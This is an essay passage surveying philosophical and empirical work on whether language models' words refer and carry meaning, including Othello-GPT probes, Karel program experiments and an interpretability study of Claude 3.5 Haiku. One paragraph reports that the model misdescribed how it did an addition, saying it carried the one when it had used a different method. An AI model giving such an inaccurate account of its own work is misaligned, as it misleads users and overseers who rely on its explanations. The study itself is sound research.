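Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that speakers need any contact with the things they refer to. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano from a one-sentence article that wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. The message is false, since Gödel proved the result, but it still refers to Peano because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody.

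A language model's training text comes from people whose words are connected, through their history of use, to the things they refer to. Whether the model's own words inherit that connection depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through text on a screen. They suggest that most people would accept that Izzy can refer to the mathematician Peano.

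Mandelkern and Linzen's argument could succeed without refuting Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words have that relation. For example, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke couldn't pick him out of a photograph.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a reference requires an intention to do so. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. When that person uses the name for the pet, it doesn't refer to the emperor. Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she has in mind determines whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. They argue that language models can't have such intentions,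 partly because a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever sense is relevant.

That last point is true only of the model's input. A GPT-type network recalculates its numbers for each token at every layer, taking earlier tokens into account, so the numbers for "bat" after "cricket" soon differ from those for "bat" after "cave". This removes one reason for ruling out that the model intends anything, though it doesn't show that it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's text by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Their conclusion therefore doesn't limit how useful a model can be, whereas Bender and Koller expected a text-only system to fail in practice.

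### An even split

Researchers in language processing were just as divided. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) thought it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael, who had analysed the octopus debate, and colleagues asked researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Respondents split almost exactly in half (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022).

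Respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it may be a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in 2023 that thought experiments alone would not settle whether models trained on text represent meaning. She wanted researchers to find out whether the models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

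### A board that the training data never showed

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such structure in a small GPT-type network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, with one token for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input included no information that there was a board, that C4 is next to B4 or that discs change colour.

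After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time in games it had never seen.

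They then trained a probe, a small network that takes the numbers Othello-GPT computes internally and classifies each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when Othello-GPT's parameters were random.

A good probe score doesn't prove that the network uses a representation of the board. The rules and the list of moves determine the position, so if the network merely stored the moves, a powerful enough probe might learn to work out the position itself. The network could also contain information about the board that has no effect on its predictions.

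Li and colleagues therefore altered the numbers inside the network until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network uses the board, its predictions should fit the altered position. The researchers compared its top predictions with the moves that would now be legal, and counted both wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network can't have copied its response to those positions from a game in its training data.

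In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler form of the same representation. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers had correctly identified about 75 per cent of squares as black, white or empty. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, its accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 per cent. A probe this simple has little capacity to reconstruct the board itself. They could also change a disc's colour in the model's representation by adding a fixed set of numbers at each layer, which left only 0.10 errors per position.

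But Othello-GPT doesn't always work from a complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect it uses shortcuts, since late in the game most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Altering the board representation still changes its predictions at this stage, so it probably uses several methods at once.

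*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also takes results from models trained on Othello games as support for the view that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns. These results are a serious problem for the claim that sequences of symbols carry too little signal about what lies behind them. However, Othello is unusually easy to learn about, because every recorded move is legal and has exact consequences, while people's messages can be vague or false. Othello-GPT has also learned only the game's structure, since the move sequences don't indicate that the pieces are discs or that they are black and white rather than red and green.

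### A robot and the Java case

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a case closer to Bender and Koller's Java example. They used Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. They trained a network on 500,000 programs of six to ten commands. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the situation before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

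Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A probe might again have computed these from a stored list of commands. To check, they gave the commands new meanings, calculated what the robot would then have done, and trained new probes to read this from the same internal numbers. If the network had stored only the list, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

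| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the network represents something about what the commands really do. But the largest probe still scored 76 per cent with scrambled meanings, which suggests that it can work out many of the answers itself. The gaps between the columns are therefore better evidence about the network than the scores themselves.

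Jin and Rinard's network learned some meaning from the examples just by predicting the next token, as Michael had expected, without being specially equipped to interpret tests, which Bender and Koller had thought necessary. The experiment doesn't cover the strict Java case, in which the system never sees an input or output. It also used a tiny language without loops or conditions, and provided five worked examples for every few commands, which real code rarely does.

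### Patchy models of the world

Evidence from ordinary language is less exact. Roma Patel and Pavlick ran an experiment similar to Michael's story of the octopus and the colour lavender. They gave language models a few examples that connected words with a simple world, such as a grid drawn in text to show what "left" means, and then tested related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest GPT-3 could handle several words that the examples hadn't covered. Piantadosi and Hill infer that such models already have the right relations between words. If so, the "toe hold" that Bender asked for can be small, at least for colours and directions, which have a very regular structure. But the grid was itself made of text, so the experiment was very different from showing the octopus a real flower.

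In March 2025, Anthropic published a study that traced computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the altered Othello boards, but from a commercial model answering in English.

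The study also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the size of the answer while another found its last digit, and together they produced the correct sum. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not the method it had used.

Other networks perform well despite having an incoherent model of their world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always produced valid directions, but the street maps that Vafa's team reconstructed from the networks' predictions contained impossible streets. Some networks also performed badly when given unexpected detours.

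### Training on more than text

Anthropic had trained the model in the Claude study with feedback on its answers as well as on predicting text, so the study is not a clean test of Bender and Koller's thesis. The thesis applies even less to the leading models of 2026, which developers also train on images and often audio, and reward when the code they write gives the right result. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on images and other sensory data as a way to ground a model's words in something other than text.

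Bender and Koller's original argument excluded such training, so the success of these models doesn't refute it. The argument gives no reason to expect these models to fail, but it doesn't show that they understand, either. A system can receive pictures and gain little from them, as the BabyLM entries did.

Human ratings may matter as much as pictures in training models to represent meaning. Pictures mostly help with conventional meaning, while ratings carry information about what a speaker intends to communicate, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls speaker meaning. If a user complains of the cold and a rater ranks an offer to close the window above a remark about the temperature, the ranking gives the model evidence of the user's intent, which Bender and Koller thought a listener has to work out.
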